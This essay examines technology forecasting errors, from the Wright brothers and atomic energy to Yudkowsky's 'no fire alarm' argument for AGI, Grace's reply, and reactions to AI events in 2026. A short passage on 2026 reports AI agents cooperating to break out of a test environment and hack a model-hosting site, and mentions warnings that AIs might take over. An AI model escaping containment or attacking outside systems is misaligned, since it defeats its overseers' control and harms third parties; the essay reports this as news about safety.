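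The atomic bomb did not at first make destruction cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. An extra atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000. The evidence is thin, because the $16,800 rests on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The nuclear figures also cover the whole weapon, while the TNT figure covers only the explosive. Still, the large gain in destruction per dollar came only later, as nuclear weapons became cheaper and more powerful.

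AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people keep searching for small improvements to them. Whether a technology counts as a sudden jump can also depend on the measure. The first Atlantic telegraph carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when a ship took more than a week. For short messages, that was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

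Not all of these jumps were surprises. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was perhaps 400 years ahead of the trend, but the engineer who designed it, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, can't have been surprised by its size. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft in the 1950s, and Grace notes that anyone who followed both trends could have predicted the leap in speed when a rocket first had the range to cross an ocean. High-temperature superconductors are closer to Rutherford's case. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

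Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess and the ImageNet contest, contained a jump of ten or more years' progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly that being four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. A reader commenting on Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* argues that findings of smooth progress like these make the distinction between gradual and sudden progress almost useless. A few specialists may see steady progress for years, but the result can still surprise everyone else, as large European ships surprised the Aztecs.

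### Which way forecasts lean, and how famous cases mislead

These cases and studies suggest that people who announce new technologies more often expect them too soon than too late. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied technology bubbles, agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that forecasts are generally far too optimistic, and gives mobile phones and computers as exceptions. Solar power is another. But this tendency is probably weaker than it looks, because researchers have many more optimistic forecasts to check than pessimistic ones. Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought would happen, but few people have published a similar list of innovations that they thought would not.

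Writers who collect stories of foolish experts have the opposite bias, because a famous person's dismissal makes a good story if events soon refute it. When a technology fails to arrive, no single event shows that the forecast was wrong. Bhabha's prediction about fusion expired in 1975 without any event as memorable as the first reactor in Chicago.

Comparing AI Impacts' work with Sempere's gives a rough idea of how much this selection can matter. AI Impacts' researchers started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and chose trends that looked promising. Of the trends they measured, 32% had a large, clear jump, which they warn is at best an upper limit for technologies in general. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four of those, or 8% of the list, would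 meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Sempere relied on quick reading and his own judgement, so the fourfold difference is not exact, but it is in the direction we would expect from selection.

Choosing forecasters fairly does not settle how accurate they were either. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes commissioning a review of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he picked because they were not famous merely for having been right. He found the results encouraging. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises the opposing view of the programmer Dan Luu, who examined futurists' predictions in detail and thought their record quite bad.

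The first premise of the argument for early safety work is therefore true if it means only that eminent experts have sometimes dismissed a technology that was about to arrive, as Rutherford did. It is false as a general rule, because experts have been at least as likely to promise too much. Forecasters should allow for large errors in both directions, especially more than ten years ahead, and should not move every date closer because of Rutherford. None of these studies counted the dismissals that held up, so we can't tell from them how often a dismissal comes just before success.

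## Why people close to a technology misjudge its timing

When Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, he confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years", and that they were flying two years later. In the version that Aviation Quotations prints, he added that the shock had made him refrain "from all prediction" ever since.

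The last part was untrue. Ten months earlier, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he had told Chanute, an engineer and friend, that he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. The speech was meant to entertain, so its other details may also be unreliable.

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which Wilbur Wright recalled a prediction that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so this is roughly equivalent to fifty years. The figure of a thousand years in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement comes from Orville's later recollection, and the university's page suggests that the number grew in the retelling.

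Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, suggests that Wright might have invented the remark, misremembered it, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. A reader replied that Aird had no evidence for any of these. Wright's second account makes invention less likely, and the events of that year support frustration. That summer's glider had produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated. Yet within weeks Wright told engineers in Chicago that two of the three main difficulties of flight were partly solved and that balance and steering remained (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, 1901). He probably would not have said this if he had really expected to wait fifty years.

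The brothers had calculated lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, a figure for the wing's shape and angle, and a constant called Smeaton's coefficient. Engineers had used 0.005 for the constant for almost 150 years. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, the Wrights built a wind tunnel that autumn, tested dozens of model wings, and had found by mid-December that this value was wrong. The true value is about 0.0033, so this error alone had made them expect about 50% more lift than they could get. Wright's gloom came from this error, which he corrected within four months.

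### A missing ingredient

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted bad forecasts into two groups in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of imagination, forecasters reason correctly from what they know but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In a failure of nerve, they have all the facts but can't accept the conclusion.

Clarke's main example of failed imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars are made of. Two years after Comte's death, the chemist Robert Bunsen and the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff showed how to identify elements from the light they emit. Rutherford's remark about atomic energy is another example, since he made it before anyone had discovered fission. Forecasters can't predict when such a discovery will happen, but they can account for the possibility of one.

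The American astronomer Simon Newcomb allowed for new discoveries and still misjudged flight. Shortly before the Wrights flew, he argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man a long way through the air, and suggested that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might be needed. Clarke calls this a failure of nerve because earlier experimenters had already written down "all the basic facts of aeronautics". That is too harsh on Newcomb, since the accepted value of one of those facts, Smeaton's coefficient, was wrong. But flight had lacked a light engine for longer than it had lacked anything else, and engines had been improving steadily for decades. By 1903 the Wrights' engine gave about as much power for its weight as a bird's muscle. Anyone who had plotted the improvement in engines could have made a rough forecast without waiting for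 a discovery.

People also misjudge timing by assuming that only one combination of parts will work. Gwern writes in *Forking Path* that critics of a technology tend to treat each of its present parts as indispensable, even though the effort fails only if every alternative fails. If four independent routes to a goal each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A specialist who examines the routes one by one could correctly call each of them unlikely to work. The chance that at least one works is lower if the routes share a weakness, as the early designs for fusion reactors did.

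Some assumed prerequisites turn out to be unnecessary. In *The Order We Assumed*, Zinner (2026) looks back at a February 2026 forecast that treated some AI milestones as prerequisites for others because human researchers work in that order. Mathematicians normally read a proof before they accept it, but they accepted a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had written a conventional explanation of it.

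### The best-informed group, and its secrets

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that the people who know most determine when a technology arrives, while most experts use only their own knowledge to judge how far away it is. To know that AGI is decades away, he writes, someone would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people seldom understand a problem that well until they have nearly solved it. He doubts that anyone outside the leading project can forecast its success more than a year or two ahead.

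The history of flight supports him well. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a real flying machine. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* counts 69 days from that editorial to the first flight. The newspaper knew that the machine built by Samuel Langley, the well-funded head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just fallen into the Potomac, but it knew nothing useful about the work of the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers from Ohio.

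Wilbur Wright knew more about flying than anyone alive, but he misjudged how fast others were catching up. Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed* quotes a letter from late 1906 in which he said he was convinced that nobody else would have a practical flyer within five years. He repeated the prediction on 1 January 1908, and Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* records that Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France twelve days later. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909. Wright's mistake was partly excusable, because Farman's flight was still far short of what the Wrights had done in 1905, and French designers learned from watching Wright fly in 1908.

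Secrecy widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else. While the brothers were still flying near Dayton, Wright told Chanute they had decided to keep their experiments "strictly secret". American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* reports that by October 1905 they had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, and that they then stopped flying until 1908, with the press and public still unaware of the machine.

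Clarke blames secrecy about the atomic bomb for one of his examples of a failure of nerve, but the case doesn't fit that explanation. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated correctly in the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would be more than 90% fuel and could carry hardly anything. That made it useless with ordinary explosives, but not with an atomic bomb. Clarke thinks anyone who knew that the bomb weighed five tons could have worked out that a rocket of about 200 tons would carry it between continents. But Cherwell knew about the bomb project and could not have mentioned it in public. Vannevar Bush also knew about it, and he still told senators that December that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years", so secrecy can't account for his doubts. Bush may not have been wrong, since the first such rocket flew almost twelve years later.

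Secrecy has also mattered less in AI than in either of those cases. In 2020 Aird thought that AI development was, if anything, worryingly open. Forecasters failed to predict the 2022 MATH result even though the methods behind it were mostly public. AI development may be becoming more secretive. Zinner mentions talk in November 2026 of unpublished cryptography results at AI laboratories, though nobody has confirmed it.

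### Difficulty with today's tools

A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, another astronomer, William Pickering, told the public not to expect much speed from them. He reasoned that the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of the speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour would take 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower, so "with our present devices" an aeroplane had no hope of racing a car. The arithmetic is right for an aeroplane of the same shape, but in 1912 a French monoplane passed 100 miles an hour on about 140 horsepower because its designers had greatly reduced its air resistance.

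Yudkowsky hears the same reasoning from heads of AI laboratories who describe how hard it is to get present systems to work. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks, the most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard because they move on from problems that have become easy, so their sense of difficulty stays the same while the tools improve.

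Judging a technology by its current performance sometimes gives the right answer. In *Not even wrong*, Evans compares the Wrights' machine with the Bell Rocket Belt, which carried one person through the air for 21 seconds. Both were expensive toys. The aeroplane had an obvious path to improvement, but the belt could not avoid burning almost a litre of fuel a second. A sceptic who looked only at the belt's performance at the time would have been right for more than half a century. Evans concludes that a forecaster needs a theory of why a technology will or won't improve.

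### Percentages read as straight lines

Benchmark scores are also easy to misread. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, make this easier to see. Suppose that a model starts at 2% and that its odds double every six months. A forecaster who sees the first two scores and draws a straight line through them will do badly:

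| Months | Score if the odds keep doubling | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 18 | 14% | 8% |
| 30 | 40% | 12% |
| 42 | 72% | 15% |
| 54 | 91% | 19% |

Scores on FrontierMath followed roughly this pattern, but rose faster. The best score went from 2% to about 40% during 2025, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 33. The same growth in odds in 2026 would have brought the score to about 96% by the end of the year, while a straight line would have reached 78%. By September, the best score was 94%.

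Todd also wrongly guessed that progress would slow to halfway between its faster pace after 2024 and its older pace. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Neither correction works everywhere. Revenue has no ceiling at 100%, yet most forecasters underestimated it too. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion a year, may turn out too high.

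### Forecasts with no model behind them

Yudkowsky claims that most confident statements about AGI, near or far, aren't based on any model of future progress. His evidence is a conference panel, held some months before his 2017 essay, at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years.

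After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50 to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90%. A few months later, a program reached about 70%.

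The Winograd prediction seems to have held narrowly. The best published score was around 70% in early 2019 and passed 80% later that year. Yudkowsky credits the panellist for leaving a margin. He thinks the question made the panel consult their real expectations for the first time, and that anyone who can say what is impossible in ten years should already have a list of what is impossible in two.

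Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive feat that couldn't be done in two years, which requires knowing exactly where the limit of two-year progress lies. A panellist could be sure that AGI was more than ten years away, and therefore more than two, without knowing that limit. Similarly, we can be sure that nobody will high-jump four metres next year without knowing whether somebody will clear 2.46. Some of the silence may also have been prudence, because Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his staff to work on whatever the panellists named. The episode is good evidence that the panel didn't know where the limit was, but weaker evidence that they had no grounds for thinking AGI lay beyond it.

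Forecasts based on an explicit model can also be badly wrong. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell published several pages of mathematics showing that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off to bring one pound back from the Moon. Clarke puts the right figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he chose a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel countering gravity, even though better assumptions had been in print for twenty years.

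### Why people also promise too soon

The planning fallacy, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the habit of estimating how long a project will take from one's own plan rather than from how long similar projects took. Langley expected to try his full-sized flying machine before the end of 1899, but it was not ready until the autumn of 1903, and it then failed. People can also be too pessimistic about their own work. In 1901 Wright overestimated how long flight would take, and a week before OpenAI's researchers announced that their system had solved one of the Millennium problems, they expected it to solve none.

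Predicting early success can also help people raise money from backers. Around the start of 1906, three leading figures in French aviation, including the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, predicted that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later, Wright noted that this had not happened. We can't tell whether the three believed their prediction. Incentives can also favour later dates. Wright was trying to sell aeroplanes to governments, and a government that thought his rivals were five years behind had less reason to wait for a better offer.

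A forecaster who is right about an invention may still expect it to be used sooner than it is. Harper's Magazine's *They Wouldn't Believe* (1955) reports Orville Wright's guess that, just after the first flights, the brothers might have taken $10,000 for all their rights worldwide. In January 1908 Wright complained that their real difficulty was persuading army officers that an aeroplane could be practical, and that French failures had hurt sales more than French successes had, because the failures made officers doubt every aeroplane. By contrast, the US Army had paid for the atomic bomb, knew exactly what it wanted it for, and used it three weeks after the first test.

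### What a dismissal is worth

Since experts err in both directions, what should we conclude when they say that something is decades away? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer if we know how often they say it when it is true and how often when it is false. Suppose that experts say "decades away" in 90% of cases where a technology really is far off, and in 60% of cases where it is within five years. Suppose also that, before hearing from them, we give this technology a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Then

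P(near | dismissal) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 0.07.

The dismissal has lowered the chance from 10% to 7%, but most precautions worth taking at 10% are still worth taking at 7%.

Experts dismiss most technologies, whether near or far, so it is more informative when they don't. They hold back from dismissing 40% of near technologies but only 10% of far ones, so when they don't dismiss a technology, the chance that it is near rises from 10% to 0.04 / 0.13, or 31%.

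The percentages here are invented, and the famous stories aren't enough to estimate the real ones. The examples of Wright, Rutherford and Fermi show that the 60% should be above zero, but all three spoke when the technology was close, so their examples are not evidence about the 90%.

An expert's dismissal of a technology gives no information about its timing only if experts are equally likely to dismiss it whether it is within five years or further off. If they dismiss it 90% of the time in both cases, our 10% chance that it arrives within five years stays at 10%. Yudkowsky comes close to saying this when he writes that not seeing how to do a thing feels the same fifty years before it happens as it does two years before. But he accepts that insiders eventually see it coming, as Fermi did by the last few months. Suppose experts dismiss a technology 90% of the time until six months before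 it arrives, then stop completely. Over the five years before it arrives, they dismiss it 81% of the time on average, so a dismissal lowers our 10% to 9.1%. On Yudkowsky's view, then, a dismissal is very weak evidence of a longer wait.

An expert's dismissal would be evidence that a technology is near only if experts dismissed near technologies more often than distant ones. Clarke's First Law, which holds that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong", doesn't show that they do, because Clarke took it from a collection of failures. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. If that happened regularly, dismissals could bring technologies closer, but nobody has shown that it does.

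Hearing the same view from several experts adds less evidence if they didn't reach it independently. If five of them dismissed the technology independently, each dismissal would multiply the odds by two-thirds, and our 10% would fall to about 1.4%. But experts who read the same papers and struggle with the same tools tend to make the same mistakes, and the panel that Yudkowsky questioned had been agreeing with one another.

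## Whether a clear warning will come first

People who distrust experts' dismissals could still wait for stronger evidence than an opinion before preparing for AGI. The argument's third premise is that no signal everyone accepts will come early enough to leave time to prepare. Yudkowsky defends this premise in his 2017 essay, starting from an unusual account of what fire alarms do.

### Permission to leave the building

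Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire. He can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, and he thinks smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence. Yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when the alarm rings. He thinks this is because the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows it is time to go, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving.

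A fire alarm in this sense makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger that people may already suspect, whereas evidence makes them think the danger is more likely. A striking result could privately convince every AI researcher that AGI was close without being an alarm, if each of them still expected the others to laugh at the idea.

Yudkowsky relies on a famous experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). Male students at Columbia University came to be interviewed about student life and filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Smoke began to drift in through a vent. The psychologists watched through one-way glass and ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

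| Who was in the room | Number tested | Smoke reported |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 students | 18 students (75%) |
| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | 8 groups | 3 groups (38%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 students | 1 student (10%) |

If each member of a three-person group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). With only eight groups, the observed 38% is imprecise, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

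Being in a group also made the students slower to notice. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, gives the typical delay as about 5 seconds for students on their own and more than 20 seconds for the first person in a group. This explains little of the difference, since the groups still had several minutes to act.

Yudkowsky reports the numbers correctly, but he is slightly wrong to say that five of the groups "didn't react", since failing to report smoke is not the same as ignoring it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the psychologists' report that the nine students who stayed in the room with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window.

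Yudkowsky also explains the result differently from the psychologists. He thinks people stay because they don't want to look panicky. When Latané and Darley questioned the students afterwards, those who had stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a truth gas. The psychologists concluded that seeing others stay calm had led them to judge the smoke harmless. If Yudkowsky is right, worried people need permission to act, but if the psychologists are right, many people aren't worried yet, and better evidence might move them without any alarm. The interviews don't settle this, because people don't reliably report their own embarrassment.

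The experiment didn't include a fire alarm either. It is good evidence that being around others makes people slow to act on an ambiguous sign, but it doesn't show that an alarm would prevent the delay.

### Why every sign could be disputed

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AI will produce signs that AGI is coming but no clear warning. One is that the first impressive things a machine does tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov showed some progress in AI, but it also showed that a machine can play chess without much general ability. He thought AlphaGo was a more serious sign because its methods were more general. But he wrote that to know that a Go champion means AGI within ten years, we would need to watch a thousand Earths go through the same history.

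Another reason is that, as Yudkowsky reads their articles, prominent researchers will believe AGI is close when they can see how to build it with their present tools, when their work stops feeling hard, and when their systems seem really intelligent to them. All of these would come at about the same time as AGI itself.

He also observes that nobody who wants to wait has said what alarm they are waiting for, how many years it would leave before AGI, and which projects should start only then. A person with a real plan to wait would have specified all three. He suspects that people without such a plan will say "later" again when the next sign comes.

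From this he predicted that no undisputed and socially accepted sign would come ten, five or even two years before AGI. But he expected the evidence to grow. He imagined a flood of papers that might lead sober sceptics to say AGI was perhaps only 15 years off, while others protested that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation.

AI systems now do both, and the argument that people overestimated how hard such tasks were gets weaker as the list of tasks grows. Chess may have been easier than it looked, but it is much less likely that Go, Olympiad problems, professional programming and unsolved mathematics all were for unrelated reasons, especially when one general model can do several of them. Sceptics can still reasonably dispute how long the remaining steps will take.

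### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), she doubts that even fire alarms work as he describes. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the person sitting among actors did not leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left promptly when someone in a vest told them to.

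She thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people and make a noise that nobody wants to sit through. In schools and dormitories, an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave when one sounds. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides the smoke they think they smell. Most of these effects come in degrees, so partial alarms are useful too. For example, it was easier in 2021 to ask colleagues whether they had seen what GPT-3 could do than to tell them that AI seemed frightening.

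Grace draws on two films, some tweets about ignored alarms and guesses about her own behaviour, which show that fire alarms can fail but not how often. Her examples of risks other than building fires are stronger. In the 1970s a few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference on how to do such work safely, though some scientists objected to the end. A few researchers also suspected that chemicals in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed them, and several countries banned the sprays.

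In both cases, people acted without waiting for a disaster that nobody could dispute. Partial evidence was enough for some countries to give up spray cans, but the worldwide treaty on ozone came only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. That dramatic discovery may have helped bring about the treaty.

Grace's practical advice also differs from Yudkowsky's. He thinks people who expect no alarm should act now, while she thinks they should follow new evidence as it appears, allow for people's tendency to look calm around others, and decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. They could then act on a sign that hasn't convinced everyone.

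For the forecaster described earlier, waiting until 2036 adds 15 percentage points to the risk that ten years of safety work will finish too late. If people wait but start as soon as they see a sign that convinces *them*, and such a sign comes at least ten years before AGI with probability q, the added risk is 15 × (1 − q) points. If q is 0.6, it falls to 6 points. If convincing signs come only two years ahead, q is 0 and the full 15 points remain. Yudkowsky's premise about warning can therefore be too strong as stated but still right for deciding when to start, if the signs that persuade researchers and their funders come late.

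### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called it the "evidence dilemma". If officials act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave society exposed, perhaps when it is too late to do anything.

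Acting too early is easier to correct than acting too late, because a parliament can repeal a pointless rule but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This favours acting early, but on its own it would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined danger, so the decision must also depend on what people would give up for the precaution. Weak evidence could justify Szilard's £2,000 experiment but would not justify a worldwide halt to AI development.

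A partial solution is to decide on the response before the evidence arrives. A company can commit to stronger security if a test shows its model could help build a weapon, or a government can require evidence of safety before a release. Grace makes the same point about alarms. People build them, and whoever chose how much smoke would set off the siren could be cautious without looking scared because there was no fire at the time. Such a rule helps only if people still follow it when the condition is met, and following it may be expensive by then.

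### The signs of 2026

Events in 2026 were the first serious test of Yudkowsky's prediction. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, he and many other computer scientists would have said that AI would not take over without warning. First, they thought, we would see AI agents escaping from containment and conspiring to hack websites, then machines solving Millennium problems, and only then would it be time to panic.

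He wrote this on 15 September, a week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. By then, OpenAI's agents had also worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, exchanging tens of thousands of messages as they went (Thompson, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, 2026). OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

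Aaronson has no patience with people who respond to each such event by naming another that would *really* change their minds, which he calls a "neverending shell game". He concedes that he was wrong and Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. He listed the signs from memory, after the fact, so his list deserves some of the same doubt as Wilbur Wright's speech in Paris, but he had no obvious reason to invent a mistake of his own. He changed his mind when the signs came, which makes him a counterexample to the more pessimistic part of Yudkowsky's essay.

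Others changed their forecasts in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, said he now expected it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects this and other revisions, many of which followed a METR report on the pace of AI research. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

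Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but complains that people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. If so, the METR report worked much as Grace thinks alarms do, by giving people something to cite besides their own judgement. But outsiders had good reason to discount claims by companies that profit from sounding advanced, so they were sensible to wait for an independent report, which gave them new evidence.

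Surveys are a better guide to how far opinion has moved than famous converts, because sceptics who haven't changed their minds rarely make news. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a striking result for people in the field, but it combines two very different policies, counting those who want a slightly slower pace together with those who want to shut the laboratories. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of the American public thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

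Some people inside the industry set out to create common knowledge. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in the statement that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

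### Smoke that people talk about

If an alarm is anything that makes it respectable to worry, 2026 came close to having one. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Thompson reports that dozens of politicians then called for new safety rules. The heads of rival companies asked for a slowdown. These people seem not to have been very afraid of looking foolish. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction, unless Brockman was right that the AGI era began that same month, because then the alarm did not come before AGI.

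But people did not agree on what to do. Axios quotes the US Treasury as telling the companies "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". In Grace's film, people left when someone in a vest told them to, but in 2026 the closest thing to such an authority opposed a pause.

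The comparison with fire also leaves out competition. Someone who walks out of a burning building is safer whether or not others follow, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead and leave the danger almost unchanged. Common knowledge of the danger removes the embarrassment, but each company also needs to know that its rivals will slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gives competing incentives as the reason a slowdown may not happen.

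Even people who share a fear find it hard to agree on a response. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at a safety conference in October that tried to list the conditions under which companies should let AI systems design better successors. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others proposed conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because the members had different outcomes in mind.

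He also finds it very hard to name a task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon, and Yudkowsky's panel fell silent when asked a similar question. Yet some researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every mental task "live their lives as before". Yudkowsky's alarm was supposed to free people who were already worried to act, but these researchers seem to have accepted the forecast without deciding that they should do anything about it.

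Forecasters also still disagree about timing. In a debate Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself past any human expert, before 2029. A 20% chance within little more than two years is more than enough to justify safety research now. Erdil and Christiano disagree about how drastic the measures should be, but given these odds, neither has grounds to wait.

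The events of 2026 therefore look most like the gradual escalation that Grace describes. People noticed warning signs, discussed them publicly and began to argue about how to respond. That is much better than in the 1968 experiment, where people sat silently as smoke filled a waiting room. The warning was enough for research that a few convinced people can do, but it has not yet been enough for measures that need rivals to act together. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, is more pessimistic. He expects the answers only when it is too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

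Whether this warning came early depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows. If it arrives by the end of 2028, worrying about it will have become respectable only about two years beforehand, and Yudkowsky will have been nearly right. If it arrives in 2040, people will have had fourteen years' notice, though by 2035 many of them may have decided it was a false alarm.

A quicker test would be to ask today's sceptics to write down which event would change their minds and what they would then support, and to check whether they follow through when it happens. Aaronson passed an informal version of this test. If most of the others pass too, people can agree in advance on what counts as a warning, and waiting for one becomes a more reasonable plan. If most of them name a new event instead, Yudkowsky was right that people tend not to act on warning signs. The same test applies to governments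 and companies that promise to slow down when a model reaches some level of ability, but it will be harder for them to pass because they could lose their lead by keeping the promise.

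## Why safety work would have to come before a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which an AI system could do serious harm unless certain protections already exist. A company names one when it promises to slow down once its model reaches some level of ability. A model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be past such a threshold if nothing stopped novices from using it that way. It would be much less dangerous if it reliably refused and if the companies that sell synthetic DNA checked their customers' orders. The threshold therefore depends on the protections as well as the model, and a system could cross one well before it counts as AGI.

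The fourth premise of the argument for early preparation is that safety work has a long lead time, which is the time between starting it and having a usable result, and that people must finish it before the danger arrives. For most technologies, people don't have to finish it that early, because they can still fix the problem after the first failure. The United States began to require safety tests for new medicines in 1938, after a poisonous one had killed about a hundred people, and the tests have protected patients since. Safety work has to come first only if the first failure could be too big to recover from.

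### What waiting costs

The earlier calculation for AGI also applies to a capability threshold, with F(t) as the chance that a model crosses it within t years. Work that starts today and takes L years will finish too late with probability F(L). Suppose the work takes six years, and a forecaster puts the chance of crossing the threshold at 25% within six years and 40% within nine. Starting now leaves a 25% chance of finishing too late. Waiting three years raises that chance to 40%, because the work would finish in year nine.

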